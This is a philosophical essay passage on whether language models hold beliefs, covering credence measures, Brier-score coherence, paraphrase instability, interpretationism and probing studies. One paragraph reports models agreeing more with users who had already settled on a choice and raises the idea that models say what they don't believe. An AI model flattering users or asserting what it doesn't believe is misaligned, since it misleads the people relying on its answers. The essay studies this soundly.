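Here as(*p*) is the total probability of replies that assent to "Is it the case that *p*?", and ds(*p*) is the total probability of replies that dissent. If a model gives 64% to "yes" and similar replies, 16% to "no" and similar replies, and the rest to evasions, its credence in *p* is 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.16) = 0.8.

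The formula doesn't guarantee that the credences in *p* and not-*p* add up to 1. Suppose the same model has a credence of 0.6 in not-*p*. Hofweber and colleagues use an argument by the philosopher James Joyce to show why a model that aims at truth should avoid credences that don't add up to 1. The Brier score measures inaccuracy as the sum of the squared distances between the credences and the truth values, with 1 for true and 0 for false.

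| Credence in *p* | Credence in not-*p* | Brier score if *p* is true | Brier score if *p* is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The coherent pair in the second row is closer to the truth whether *p* is true or false. Joyce proved that incoherent credences always have such an alternative.

Paraphrase is a problem for the definition because a credence belongs to a proposition, but the prompt has to contain a sentence, and two sentences that express the same proposition can produce different numbers. Averaging over many wordings would give a single number, but someone would have to decide which wordings to include. The formula would also count a preference for the word "no", like the preferences Huang measured, as a degree of disbelief.

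Inconsistent answers are also hard to interpret on this view, because a model trained first on contradictory text and then for truthfulness may contradict itself either because it is irrational or because it learned the contradictory text well. Hofweber and colleagues propose to distinguish these explanations by training models on text with a known amount of contradiction. They report that in a first experiment of this kind, the model's probabilities seemed to track that amount.

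Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for a representation inside a model to count as belief-like. It should be coherent, uniform across subjects, used in producing the model's output, and accurate on questions where one would expect the model to know the answer. Coherence includes stability under paraphrase, so "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same verdict.

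All four conditions come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein point out that people aren't perfectly coherent either. They also argue that coherence alone is not enough to identify belief. A representation of what most Westerners believe could be just as coherent as a representation of what is true.

These conditions apply to internal representations, so conflicting answers are only indirect evidence against belief. A model could have a coherent representation of where Adriaan Pauw was born and still answer inconsistently because that representation has little influence on what it writes. In that case, the model would do badly on the use condition rather than the coherence condition.

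One theory Goldstein and Levinstein consider in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* is interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour. Beliefs and desires don't easily explain a model that behaves differently after a small change in the prompt. Goldstein and Levinstein think this instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires, but they suggest two replies.

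One reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. Most experimenters put each wording in a new conversation, so a changed answer to a paraphrased question would be a disagreement between two agents rather than a contradiction within one. But if an agent exists for only one answer, attributing a belief to it explains only that answer, which is the same problem that threatens fragmentation. The reply also doesn't cover contradictions within a conversation, which Holliday and colleagues found when they asked leading models related questions together.

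The other reply is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, produces the varying answers, and that models sometimes say what they don't believe. This could explain why nearly all the models Parikh tested agreed more with users who had already settled on a choice. It can't easily explain why GPT-3.5 named one skier when asked a question and another when asked its paraphrase, because neither wording suggested that the user would prefer either skier.

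### No determinate content

BERT-large gave a different birthplace for Pauw under each of three wordings. Anyone who claims that the model really represented the correct one, Amsterdam, needs a reason beyond its correctness to trust that wording over the others. There may be no fact about which birthplace the model represented. Goldstein and Levinstein mention, without assessing, a general version of this idea, that models differ so much from familiar minds that it is indeterminate how our concepts of mind apply to them.

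A model without determinate beliefs could still have internal states with content. Goldstein and Levinstein think there is a strong case that models have internal representations of the world, but they leave open whether models have beliefs and desires. Their main example is a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read the state of each square from the model's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%, and when researchers edited that activity, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. This model's internal states seem to have content, though Othello is much simpler than the subjects people ask chatbots about.

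Indeterminacy is also more plausible for some questions than for others. GPT-4.1 answered more than half of the TruthfulQA questions correctly in every wording, and those answers give no reason to doubt what it represents. The doubt is strongest where a model has almost no preference between answers. People can be similarly undecided about matters they have never considered, and no one concludes from this that they have no beliefs at all.

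This reading fails for any model and subject where a belief attributed on the basis of some of the model's behaviour also predicts other behaviour. The most capable models in Smolin and Wilder's experiment did well on a test of this kind, so they evidently had fairly determinate degrees of belief about kidney disease and werewolves. Weaker models did much worse, and many of their answers may still express nothing more definite than the wording of the prompt.
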